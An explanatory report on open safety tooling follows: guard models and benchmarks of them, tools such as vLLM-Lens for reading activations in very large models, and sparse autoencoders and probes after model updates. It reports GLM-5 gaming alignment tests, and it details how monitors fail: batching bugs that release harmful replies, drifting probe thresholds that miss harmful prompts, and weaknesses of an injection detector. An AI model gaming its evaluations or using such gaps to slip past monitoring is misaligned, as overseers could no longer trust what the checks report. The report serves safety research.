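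The operator does the rest: it pays for the hardware, writes the policy, and decides what happens to flagged content. Writing a good policy is hard for a small company, so ROOST hosts ready-made ones. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced a set in March, with advice from Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, two organisations that work on children and technology. The set covers:

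- graphic violence
- graphic sexual content
- harmful body ideals
- dangerous activities and challenges
- romantic or violent roleplay
- age-restricted goods

OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and says they don't include everything in its internal rules. A developer in Brazil, for example, would still have to translate them and decide what counts as an age-restricted product there.

Community feedback has improved at least one tool in ROOST's collection, though it has not led to an update of gpt-oss-safeguard. The gaming company Roblox contributed Sentinel, which looks for signs of child grooming across a user's recent messages. After users outside Roblox tried it, the company released a second version that is easier to install and lets other platforms test it on their own labelled data, as ROOST reported in August 2026.

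### Guards from other companies

IBM, Nvidia and Mistral released new guards in 2026, while the latest ones from Meta, Google and Alibaba date from 2025.

| Company | Latest guard | Released | Terms | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | gpt-oss-safeguard (20b and 120b) | October 2025 | Apache 2.0 | No new version by August 2026 |
| Meta | Llama Guard 4 (12B) | April 2025 | Meta's Llama 4 licence | No sign of a successor |
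| Google | ShieldGemma 2 (4B, images) | 2025 | Google's Gemma terms | No sign of a successor |
| IBM | Granite Guardian 4.1 (8B) | April 2026 | Apache 2.0 | Regular |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (4B) | 2026 | Open weights | Replaced a 2025 guard |
| Alibaba | Qwen3Guard (0.6B to 8B) | 2025 | Apache 2.0 | No sign of a successor |
| Mistral | Shieldstral (3B) | August 2026 | Apache 2.0 | New in 2026 |

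Hugging Face (2025), which hosts most of these models, announced Llama Guard 4 on the day Meta released it. In August 2026, Meta's documentation page *Llama Prompt Guard 2* still described a companion tool launched with it as new. Researchers also still use older guard models for comparison. *PGuard* (2026), a paper from November, compares its method with Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, although it tests on the newer Qwen3.5 chat models. Mistral's comparison still uses Google's original ShieldGemma from 2024 for text.

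IBM has released guard models the most steadily, with five rounds between October 2024 and April 2026, according to the timeline in LLM Reference's *Granite Guardian Models by IBM Research*. But a newer guard isn't always better at finding harm. Between versions 3.3 and 4.1, Granite Guardian's F1 score on unfamiliar safety tests fell from 0.81 to 0.79, according to figures on the download site Ollama, while its accuracy at checking whether a reply follows several instructions at once rose from 0.458 to 0.844. An operator who only wants a harm filter may have little reason to upgrade.

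### Long policies, other languages and agents

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, is the hardest outside test of gpt-oss-safeguard. Models received a long conversation and a policy and had to identify the exact set of rules that the conversation broke. The easiest policies had about 16 independent rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The hardest level had about 33 rules, which the researchers rewrote in terms from an invented framework so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew about safety.

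The researchers also gave the models one rule at a time, along with any other rules that affected it. The table shows how often each model found exactly the right set.

| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
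| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

The guard can apply an exception when someone shows it which rule the exception belongs to, but it can rarely identify that rule from a full policy. This helps explain why it did well in Mistral's test, where each item had a single question. Splitting a policy into 29 questions means running the guard 29 times, and a person has to identify beforehand which rules affect each other.

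Language models wrote the conversations and policies in *SafePyramid* and voted on the correct answers, so some of the labels are probably wrong. In a sample, human experts agreed with the models more than 90% of the time. Bad labels can't explain the guard's score of 2.0%, though, since GPT-5.5 scored 35.3% against the same labels.

There is less evidence on how well the guard works across languages. OpenAI's multilingual test used translated exam questions in 14 languages and didn't test whether the guard can apply a policy. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 85.3% in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba. That gap is at least a reason to test it carefully before relying on it in Yoruba. *Shieldstral* includes two multilingual moderation benchmarks, covering 17 and 28 languages, but Mistral ran that comparison to present its own product. A Chinese benchmark, *Who Judges the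 Judges?* (2026), warns that guards can misjudge a reply that combines a refusal with unsafe help. A platform that works in a less common language will probably have to collect and label its own test messages.

Guards do much worse on agents. *SafePro* (2026) tested two of them on unsafe instructions for professional work. Detection accuracy was 50.5% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which was given a policy written for the test, and 10.9% for Qwen3Guard, which uses fixed categories. Harmful requests in an office often look like ordinary work, and a guard without rules about the profession has no standard to check them against.

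Long agent runs also cause trouble for guards. *AgentDoG* (2026) ran ordinary guards on each step of an agent's work separately and counted the whole run as unsafe if the guard flagged any step. With a 1% false-positive rate per step and independent errors, a harmless run of 50 steps would have a 39% chance of a false alarm. Checking steps one by one also misses harm that is visible only across several steps, such as reading a customer list and later emailing it to a stranger. For this reason, some builders make separate monitors for agents' actions.

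A guard's usefulness can also depend on the model it watches, even though it needs no retraining when that model changes. *RAIL Guard* (2026) measured how often agents took unsafe actions under different kinds of checks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, checking only the text gave the lowest rate, 2.4%, compared with 6.8% for checking each action before it ran. With GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, checking the text barely helped, while checking actions worked.

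The same study shows why an operator should test again after an update. GPT-5.3 produced unsafe text less often than GPT-5.2 (9.4% against 17.0%) but took unsafe actions about twice as often (16.8% against 8.0%). An operator who looked only at the guard's reports on text would have concluded that the new model was safer.

### If the labs stop

Outsiders who use these guards depend on a few companies to keep making them. A common reply is that an open licence lets others continue the work. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* calls gpt-oss-safeguard a permanent shared resource that nobody can withdraw. This is true of the released model, because Apache 2.0 allows anyone to copy, change and redistribute it, and a downloaded copy will keep running whatever OpenAI does.

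Improving the model is harder than keeping it. *TRACE* lists the model's training data as in-house, so outsiders can train the model further but can't repeat OpenAI's original training. ROOST acknowledges that AI models don't fit the usual open-source pattern, because working on them takes sensitive data and a lot of computing power. A volunteer can fix a bug in a program by editing a line of code. If a guard model keeps missing a new kind of scam, the volunteer can try describing the scam in the policy, but if that fails, somebody has to collect examples and pay for more training.

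Outsiders can build guard models. In July 2026, Mila, an academic institute in Montreal, released an early guard that checks chatbots' replies for harmful guidance about suicide (Mila, 2026). Mistral's experiments suggest what it would take to build a successor to a larger guard. Before any safety training, the small model behind Shieldstral never flagged anything. Training on public datasets brought its F1 on unfamiliar policies to 61.1%, and adding examples written by another language model raised it to 84.4%. Mistral described the method in detail, but the method used about 50 million text examples, which is a lot for a volunteer project to process.

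Most guard models built by outsiders also start from a lab's model. WildGuard, a 2024 research guard, builds on a Mistral model, and Nvidia's 2025 guard builds on Llama. If labs stopped releasing new open-weight models, outsiders could keep training guards from the old ones, but those guards would fall further behind the models they monitor.

A community that took over a guard would also need to know whether its changes had improved it. *Toward Community-Governed Safety*, an essay by the ethicist Giada Pistilli, calls for shared benchmarks and for oversight of safeguards that isn't left to companies. In May 2026 ROOST reported that safety teams still had no reliable benchmark for comparing guards, especially those that read the user's own policy, and that it was working on the problem. A good benchmark would cost far less than a new model, and ROOST wouldn't need a lab's permission to build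 one.

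## Reading the activations of very large open models: vLLM-Lens

Anyone can download Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters, but using a probe on it also requires running the model and copying out its activations while it runs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on open-weight models for part of its research, including work on whether models behave differently when they are being tested. It found that existing tools either couldn't handle the largest models or were far too slow, so it wrote its own, vLLM-Lens, and released it as free software in spring 2026.

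### Running a trillion parameters

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) it runs on. At one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters take up 1,000 GB. A common data-centre GPU holds 80 GB, so the weights alone need at least 13 GPUs. They need 25 at two bytes per parameter and 7 at half a byte, which reduces accuracy somewhat. The real number is higher because the model also needs memory for the text it is processing.

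A single machine often holds only four or eight GPUs, so engineers have to split the model. Tensor parallelism divides every layer among several GPUs, which then combine their partial results. Pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different GPUs. The institute used both methods to run Kimi K2.5 on 16 GPUs in four machines.

Many researchers avoid all this by studying small models. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 184 papers on the insides of models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing gets 25%. Studying small models is a poor basis for oversight if the worrying behaviour appears only in large ones. Researchers at the institute found that GLM-5, with about 745 billion parameters, gamed tests of its alignment, but did not find this behaviour in smaller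 models.

Speed matters as much as memory. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the startup collected one layer's activations from Kimi K2 Thinking to train a sparse autoencoder. It needed activations for 3 billion tokens, about half the length of English Wikipedia, which would take almost a year to collect at 100 tokens per second. Goodfire modified SGLang, a free program for running models quickly, and reached 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight GPUs. At that speed, ten machines can finish in six hours. The compressed activations filled about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token.

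### How vLLM-Lens works

Programs like SGLang and vLLM, its main free rival, are called inference engines. They get much of their speed from processing many requests in one batch, which makes it harder to tell whose activations are whose. vLLM-Lens is a plugin for vLLM. PyPI's *vLLM-lens*, the project's page on the public index of Python packages, explains how it works:

1. The user sends a prompt with an extra setting that names the layers to read. vLLM-Lens intercepts the request and takes out this setting.
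2. If the model has no hooks yet, vLLM-Lens attaches them. A hook is a small function that runs when a layer finishes and can copy or change its output.
3. vLLM runs the model on a batch of requests. The hook looks up which tokens belong to which request and copies activations only for the requests that asked for them.
4. vLLM-Lens moves the copies to the computer's main memory and compresses them without losing any information.
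5. Before the reply goes back to the user, vLLM-Lens collects the activations, trims any that belong to tokens beyond the end of the reply, and sends everything back together.

Step 3 is the hardest. Suppose three requests contribute 5, 3 and 4 tokens to a batch. vLLM lays them end to end in 12 rows, so the second request has rows 6 to 8. If the first request then finishes and leaves the batch, the second one moves up. The hook therefore has to look up each request's rows every time the model runs.

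Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when this bookkeeping fails in *Language Model Security Modules*. Their system, LMSM, uses activations to decide whether to release a reply. They tied its records to rows in the batch instead of to requests, and stopped clearing the records when a new request arrived. Out of 1,704 requests, the altered system released replies to 878 harmful ones that the original had refused. Both versions used the same detector, and ordinary batching was enough to cause the errors.

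When tensor parallelism splits a model across GPUs, the GPUs combine their results at the end of each layer. Each GPU then holds the same running total, so vLLM-Lens copies it from only one.

The same hooks can add numbers to the activations while the model runs, which is called steering. Researchers at the institute have tried steering GLM-5 to suppress its awareness of being tested. An auditor can steer one request, run a probe on another and chat with the model in a third, in the same batch.

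### What the benchmarks show

The institute's main speed test used OPT-30B, an older model from Facebook that fits on one GPU. Each tool generated 1,000 replies and extracted one layer's activations for every token. vLLM-Lens was 8.1 times faster than Hugging Face Transformers, the standard library for running open models, and 10.6 times faster than the vLLM version of nnsight, a more flexible library from Northeastern University. It was 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens, a library for studying models in detail. vLLM-Lens was about 20% slower than plain vLLM, which extracted nothing.

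In a second test, the institute ran three lie-detection probes on 371 samples with models of different sizes. The last column gives the time multiplied by the number of GPUs.

| Model | Parameters | GPUs | Time | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 2 | 1 min 58 s | 4 |
| GPT-OSS | 120 billion | 4 | 1 min 56 s | 8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3 min 22 s | 54 |
| GLM-5 | 745 billion | 20 | 5 min 43 s | 114 |
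| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4 min 26 s | 71 |

The run on Kimi K2.5 used a little over one GPU-hour, which costs less than $4 at an illustrative rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. For a small audit like this one, the hard part is getting access to 16 connected GPUs.

The developers gave good reasons not to rely too heavily on their speed comparison. They had tuned vLLM-Lens on the same computing cluster they used for the tests, which may have favoured it. A much faster version of nnsight was also forthcoming. In a provisional test, it matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. The ability of vLLM-Lens to run across several machines seems the advantage most likely to last, since the developers couldn't get the older nnsight to do this without running out of memory.

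Reading activations can reduce throughput by far less than 20% on smaller models. vLLM records a sequence of GPU operations and replays it, which is faster than running the Python code each time. Ordinary Python hooks don't run during a replay, so anyone using them has to turn the recordings off. Zhang and colleagues found that this left vLLM with only 35% to 49% of its normal throughput. When they recorded the activation-copying step along with the other operations, vLLM kept at least 96%.

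*Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports similar reductions in overhead with DMI-Lib, a tool from the University of Maryland. With seven reading points in every layer, DMI-Lib had an overhead of 0.4% to 6.8%, compared with 54% to 71% for nnsight. But LMSM can't yet split a model across GPUs, and Yu and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, so neither result shows how much overhead an auditor should expect when reading Kimi K2.5.

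### Sharing one copy of a model

A research group without 16 GPUs of its own can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which keeps large open-weight models loaded and lets researchers run experiments on them through nnsight. Northeastern University runs NDIF, which started with a grant from the US National Science Foundation.

A user writes ordinary Python code that says which internal values to read or change. nnsight turns the code into an intervention graph, a list of operations and the points where they connect to the model. NDIF runs the operations as the model reaches those points and sends back only the values the user asked to save. In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the user sets three neurons in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B to 10, and the model then completes "The truth is the" with "lie". Several users can run experiments on one loaded copy of a model, so they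 don't each have to load it and pay for their own GPUs.

Sending back only a few values also saves time. Schmitt-Ulms calculates in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* that four layers of activations from a small Qwen model take up 268 MB for a prompt of about 8,000 tokens. Downloading them would take about 21 seconds on a 100 Mbps connection. If the user sends a probe to the server along with the prompt, the server can return a single score instead.

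*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a European pilot in which a team at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany set up a service based on NDIF's software, as part of a master's programme. Sixteen researchers from seven countries used the service for about six weeks in 2025 and rated it 4.2 out of 5 for ease of use. Traffic rose to more than 700 requests in a day. Slow downloads were one of the main problems, and the service sometimes crashed when a model ran across several GPUs.

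Ansbach's server had eight GPUs with 48 GB each, or 384 GB in total. The largest model its team used regularly had 70.6 billion parameters and took up five of the GPUs. A trillion-parameter model wouldn't fit on the server even at half a byte per parameter. A shared service also needs funding for hardware, and its users can only study the models the host chooses to load.

Shared services suit research better than live monitoring. A bank that runs its own copy of an open model needs a monitor on that copy, because a probe at Northeastern has no access to the activations on the bank's servers.

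### Who builds the alternatives

IBM Research started vLLM-Hook for companies that run their own models, after David Cox, a colleague at IBM, asked the researchers whether their techniques worked on vLLM. Ko, Fang and colleagues (2026) list three maintainers and eight community contributors in *vLLM Hook v1*, and offer significant contributors co-authorship of future reports. IBM's *A new way of debugging open-weight models* names the startup KRNEL as a user.

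| Tool | Builder and funding | Main use | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens | UK government institute | Probes and steering on very large models | No |
| nnsight and NDIF | Northeastern University, with public research money | Flexible experiments, on the user's own or shared GPUs | Yes |
| eDIF | German university pilot | The same kinds of experiment, for researchers in Europe | Yes, through nnsight |
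| TransformerLens | Open-source project started by Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom | Detailed study of models that a researcher can host | Yes |
| vLLM-Hook | IBM, with outside contributors | Detectors and steering on models in use | Yes, by recalculating them |
| Goodfire's engine | Startup with private investors | Collecting training data for sparse autoencoders | No |

vLLM-Lens gives up flexibility for speed. It reads only the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, and a user who wants another signal has to edit the source code. nnsight is easier to adapt because the user can refer to almost any internal value by name.

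Zhang and colleagues point out that vLLM-Lens, vLLM-Hook and DMI-Lib leave the operator to decide what the activations mean and whether to hold a reply until they have been checked. A company could install any of these tools, record a clear warning about a harmful reply and still send it if nobody had connected the detector to the step that releases text.

### Detectors that need attention weights

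Attention Tracker, the prompt-injection detector that compares attention on the user's instruction with attention on the data, can't run on vLLM-Lens. It needs the attention weights from selected heads, and fast inference engines don't keep them.

Attention weights would take up too much memory to store. In a prompt of 8,000 tokens, each attention head computes a weight for every pairing of a token with itself or an earlier token, or about 32 million weights per head. At two bytes each, the weights for a model with 1,024 heads would take up about 65 GB. Engines avoid storing them by using fused attention, which calculates the weights in small blocks, uses them immediately and discards them. Yu and colleagues list attention weights as inaccessible on vLLM for this reason.

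vLLM-Hook gets around the problem by saving the inputs to the calculation. For every token, a head computes two lists of numbers called a query and a key. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

where $q_i$ is the query of token $i$, $k_j$ is the key of token $j$, and $d$ is the length of each list. Anyone who has the queries and keys can recalculate the weights they need.

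Suppose the last token in a prompt can attend to one word of the user's instruction and two words of an email, leaving aside its attention to itself. If the exponents in the formula are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which gives a focus score of 0.67. If the first word of the email belongs to a hidden command and its exponent is 3 instead of 1, the score falls to 0.26.

The real detector averages over many heads. IBM's settings for its own Granite 3.1 8B model list 41 heads and save only the last token's query. An 8,000-token prompt therefore requires recalculating about 328,000 attention weights, a tiny fraction of the full set.

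Ko and Pin-Yu Chen, two of vLLM-Hook's maintainers, also helped create Attention Tracker, so IBM's vLLM-Hook suits that detector well. But Attention Tracker's list of attention heads applies to only one model, and recalculating the attention weights doesn't fix the detector's weakness on long agent tasks. vLLM-Hook now includes a probe that, before an agent acts, estimates how likely the next action is to follow an injected instruction. The probe reads ordinary activations, so a developer could write a similar one for vLLM-Lens.

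### Keeping up with vLLM

A tool that reads activations can stop working when the engine running the model changes, even if the model stays the same. NVIDIA's *vLLM Release 26.02* included vLLM 0.15.1 in February 2026, and by September PyPI had version 0.29.0, a pace of about two new versions a month. Version 0.22.0 contained 459 changes from 230 contributors, according to vLLM's release notes.

nnsight shows how much work this creates. Its developers rewrote their vLLM support in December 2025. In the next release, NDIF required vLLM 0.12 or later and fixed the version of another package to keep things stable. When the institute released vLLM-Lens that spring, its developers noted that nnsight worked with only one version of vLLM, 0.15.1, and therefore lacked support for the latest models. Northeastern's team has kept going: PyPI's *nnsight* shows that version 0.8.4 came out in November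 2026, still with support for vLLM.

IBM's maintainers also had to rebuild their tool. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the early vLLM-Hook took 152 to 252 milliseconds to produce the first token, compared with 12 to 34 on plain vLLM. The November 2026 version runs on vLLM's newer internal system and works with recorded GPU operations, and Ko and colleagues say these changes leave only a small slowdown. LMSM supports vLLM 0.19 and won't start in a setup it doesn't support. This is safer than running without a working monitor, but it leaves users on an older engine.

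PyPI (2026) listed vLLM-Lens 1.0.0 on 13 March and 1.1.0 on 14 April, with nothing newer by early May. The project's page names Alan Cooney as its developer and credits Sid Black with the original idea for connecting it to vLLM. A small program with one main developer is easy to change, but it could easily be neglected if that person moves to other work. The licence lets anyone take over, and the page suggests that coding agents can add new hooks, but somebody would still have to check after every change that activations reach the right request.

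Outside builders could avoid much of this work by using vLLM's own feature for exporting activations, available since version 0.18.0 and maintained by vLLM's contributors. The contributors built it for speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model by having a small one draft the next few tokens for it to check. The small model drafts better when it gets the large model's activations, so vLLM already had a way to pass them on. Schmitt-Ulms describes how the new feature sends them to a dummy model that saves them instead of drafting tokens.

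The feature saves activations only for the prompt, works only on a single machine and initially wrote everything to disk. An auditor can still capture activations for the model's replies by submitting a finished conversation as a new prompt, but a live monitor can't wait for the conversation to finish. According to IBM's *vLLM Hook*, the feature also leaves less GPU memory for serving requests, though IBM is comparing it with its own product.

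Even so, the built-in feature has already removed one maintenance problem. vLLM's *Speculators v0.5.0* (2026) explains that a library for training draft models used to depend on vLLM's internal code, and its developers had to update it by hand when that code changed. They now use the built-in feature instead. An auditor who works with finished transcripts, on a model that fits on one machine, could do the same and leave most of the upkeep to people who need the feature for commercial reasons.

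## Gemma Scope 2 and what a new model release does to probes

The tools for interpreting activations also go out of date, because each probe or sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained for a particular set of model weights. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs for every size of its open-weight model Gemma 3. By June 2026, Google had released Gemma 4, and the SAEs for it in Neuronpedia, a public library of such tools, came from a single researcher.

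### Why a probe fits only one model

A linear probe turns a list of activations $h$ into a probability $p$:

$$p = \text{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The weights $w$ and the bias $b$ depend on where one particular model keeps the information.

Suppose a model has only two activations per reply, and a builder trains a lie detector with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -1$. An honest reply at $(0, 1)$ scores −2, which gives a 0.12 probability of dishonesty. A dishonest reply at $(2, 1)$ scores 2, which gives 0.88. Fine-tuning then swaps the two activations, which moves the honest reply to $(1, 0)$ and the dishonest one to $(1, 2)$. The old probe now gives the honest reply 0.73 and the dishonest one 0.27. The activations still distinguish the two replies, and a probe with weights $(-1, 2)$ would restore the original scores, but the builder has to find those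 weights.

A smaller change can also cause errors. If the update only adds 1 to the first activation of every reply, the honest reply scores 0.50 and the dishonest one 0.98. The dishonest reply still scores higher, so the AUROC stays the same. But an operator who flags every reply that scores 0.5 or higher will now flag the honest one as well.

A probe trained on one generation of a model may not run on the next. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) had to leave out the update from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 because the two models' activation vectors have different lengths.

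SAEs have the same problem with many more weights. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe an SAE as an encoder that turns activations into features $f(h)$ and a decoder that turns the features back into an approximation $\hat{h}$:

$$f(h) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}} f(h) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned in training. Training then minimises

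$$L = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(h) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and $\lVert f(h) \rVert_0$ is the number of active features. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an SAE with an error of 0.5 and 20 active features has a loss of 0.7. One with an error of 0.2 and 60 active features has a loss of 0.8, so training favours the first. Google mostly used a variant that penalises any distance from a target number of active features, with targets ranging from 10 to 150.

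Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in one model's activations. People attach labels such as "online scams" to these directions, and a label is reliable only to the extent that its direction matches the model.

### What Google built for Gemma 3

Google DeepMind (2024) started the series with hundreds of SAEs for two sizes of Gemma 2. Its *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) extended the series to all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For this release, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data, more than 3,000 times what Goodfire stored for one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking. It trained over a trillion parameters in all, about 37 times as many as the largest Gemma 3 model has.

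The suite covers the attention output, feed-forward output and residual stream of every layer. It also includes transcoders, which approximate the calculation inside a feed-forward network, and versions for the chat models. The SAEs have between 16,000 and about a million features. For finding features linked to a behaviour, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream SAEs with about 262,000 features, of which 30 to 60 are active at a time.

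Gemma 3 came out in March 2025, so outsiders waited nine months for the full Gemma Scope 2 suite. Anyone could then use the suite under a permissive licence without paying to train it.

### What exists for newer models

In August 2026, Google's documentation page *Gemma Scope* still described tools for Gemma 3 and Gemma 2. Outsiders trained their own for Gemma 4. Neuronpedia's *Gemma-4-E2B* shows an SAE that the researcher David Chanin released in June 2026 for layer 17 of that small model. Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs* also provides one for layer 30 of the 31-billion-parameter version. Visitors to Neuronpedia could browse its features, but the site hadn't enabled the function for running their own text through the model.

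Two other outside projects cover more layers. Kruger's *60 Layers of Interpretability* provides SAEs for all 60 layers of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. Each SAE has 43,008 features. Claude and GPT-4o separately labeled 50 features per layer, which leaves more than 99.8% unlabeled. *gemma-loupe* covers all 35 layers of the small E2B model and includes the texts that most strongly activate each feature, but someone still has to read those texts and decide what the feature represents.

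Alibaba's model team, Qwen (2026), released Qwen-Scope on 30 April, which it built for Alibaba's own models. *Qwen-Scope SAEs Unlock Actionable LLM Internals*, a summary of the technical paper, describes 14 groups of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, the largest with 35 billion parameters. *Alibaba’s Qwen‑Scope*, by Old Zhang's AI Learning, reports that the SAEs for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 cover all 64 layers.

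Google and Alibaba paid for the two largest suites. Another model developer, Anthropic, is a listed supporter of Neuronpedia, the library where outsiders publish theirs. Former Apple engineer Johnny Lin created Neuronpedia, and its other supporters include Open Philanthropy and the Long Term Future Fund. The largest model with an SAE in its catalogue is Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters. Goodfire trained that SAE. The catalogue has no SAEs for trillion-parameter open models such as Kimi K2.5.

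### Reusing an SAE

When a model changes, developers can adapt existing tools instead of building new ones. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, Google took the SAEs it had trained on the base models (the versions before any chat training) and trained them further on the chat models' replies. Earlier work at DeepMind had suggested that most features survive this step.

Skipping the extra training on chat data makes little difference to an SAE's average performance but can still damage the feature a monitor needs. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared Google's base-model SAEs for five layers of a Gemma model with copies trained further on real chat conversations. Both sets disturbed the chat model's predictions by similar amounts, but the chat SAEs better reconstructed the refusal direction, which is linked to the model's refusing a request. Their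 reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.98 (about 11 degrees off), compared with 0.86 (about 31 degrees off) for the base SAEs. A refusal monitor built on the base SAEs would therefore start with a worse signal than the average scores suggest.

The deepest layers may also need separate treatment. *DLM-Scope* (2026) applied SAEs trained on the base version of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that fills in a whole text over several passes, to its chat version. These SAEs worked almost as well as ones trained on the chat version at five of the layers tested, but not at the deepest.

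How much harm compression does depends on the method. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) used Google's SAEs on copies of Gemma 3 1B with half their weights set to zero. On the original model, the SAE left 1.1% of the variation in activations unexplained. This rose to 2.4% with Wanda, a method that uses activations to help choose which weights to remove. Simply removing the smallest weights raised it to 7.7% and reduced the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5.

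Labs, unlike outsiders, can use the same shortcut on closed models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o and applied it to later versions.

Each of these experiments used only one model and its variants, so they give no reason to expect that an SAE for Gemma 3 would work on Gemma 4.

### Probes after an update

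In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that the model should refuse. The probes were left unchanged while the models went through 12 kinds of update. With several layers and repeated training runs, this gave 2,520 test cases.

Quantisation, which stores weights with less precision to save memory, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, compared with 43% to 54% for fine-tuning. The probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for the refusal probes. Two of the seven kinds of fine-tuning retrained the models' handling of personal information, which probably explains part of the difference.

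Retraining recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in the 42 cases where Duan tried it. Duan also tested a less demanding repair that needed no labels. Duan ran the same texts through the old and new models, fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although the standard was lenient. A repair counted if it recovered half the lost AUROC or brought the score above 0.70.

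Upkeep may be harder than these results suggest, because AUROC doesn't measure whether the alarm threshold still works. Shire and Kim tested thresholds on 16 public model updates. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then changed only the model. When Mistral 7B went from its base version to its chat version, false positives rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by less than 0.006. At those rates, a million harmless messages would trigger about 151,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

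The table shows what happened when developers released a new version of a model.

| Update | False positives, multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B (base) | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama 3 8B to 3.1 8B (chat) | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 to v0.2 (chat) | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B (chat) | 1.0 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
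| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini (chat) | 1.2 | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |

The Mistral update in the table is the most dangerous result because an operator would have seen fewer alarms, and might have taken that as good news, while the probe missed nearly two-thirds of the harmful prompts. A check based on Duan's AUROC criteria caught only 1.9% of the cases in which an update at least doubled or halved the false-positive rate.

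Most of the bad results came from updates that turned a base model into a chat model, and few operators would keep the same guardrail across that change. Of the eight updates in the main results that started from a model with some chat training, only two changed the false-positive rate by a factor of two or more. That proportion is a fairer estimate of the risk for someone who runs a chatbot, though it is based on only eight updates to small models.

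Probes may last longer if they read the user's text instead of the model's answer. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested whether activations in six model families carry information about a text's authorship. Probes trained on the base model worked well on the chat version when they read the words of the text, but only partly when they read the position where the model forms its answer. For Gemma 3 4B, one set of these probes did hardly better than chance at that position. Duan saw a similar pattern in a small test, where AUROC fell by 0.08 for probes on the reply and 0.03 for probes on the prompt. This is a problem for lie detectors, which need to read the reply.

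### Carrying a probe to a different model

A map between two models' activations could let a builder keep an old probe when an operator switches from, say, Llama to Qwen. As in Duan's repair, the builder uses unlabelled texts to fit the map, here a matrix $M$ and an offset $c$ such that $h_{\text{old}} \approx M h_{\text{new}} + c$. The old probe's score is then

$$w \cdot h_{\text{old}} + b \approx (M^\top w) \cdot h_{\text{new}} + (w \cdot c + b)$$

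so the new model's probe has weights $M^\top w$.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts and used them to transfer probes for truthfulness and sentiment. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC (chance is 0.5) of probes trained on the new model. If a probe trained on the new model scores 0.97, a transferred one would score about 0.88 to 0.93.

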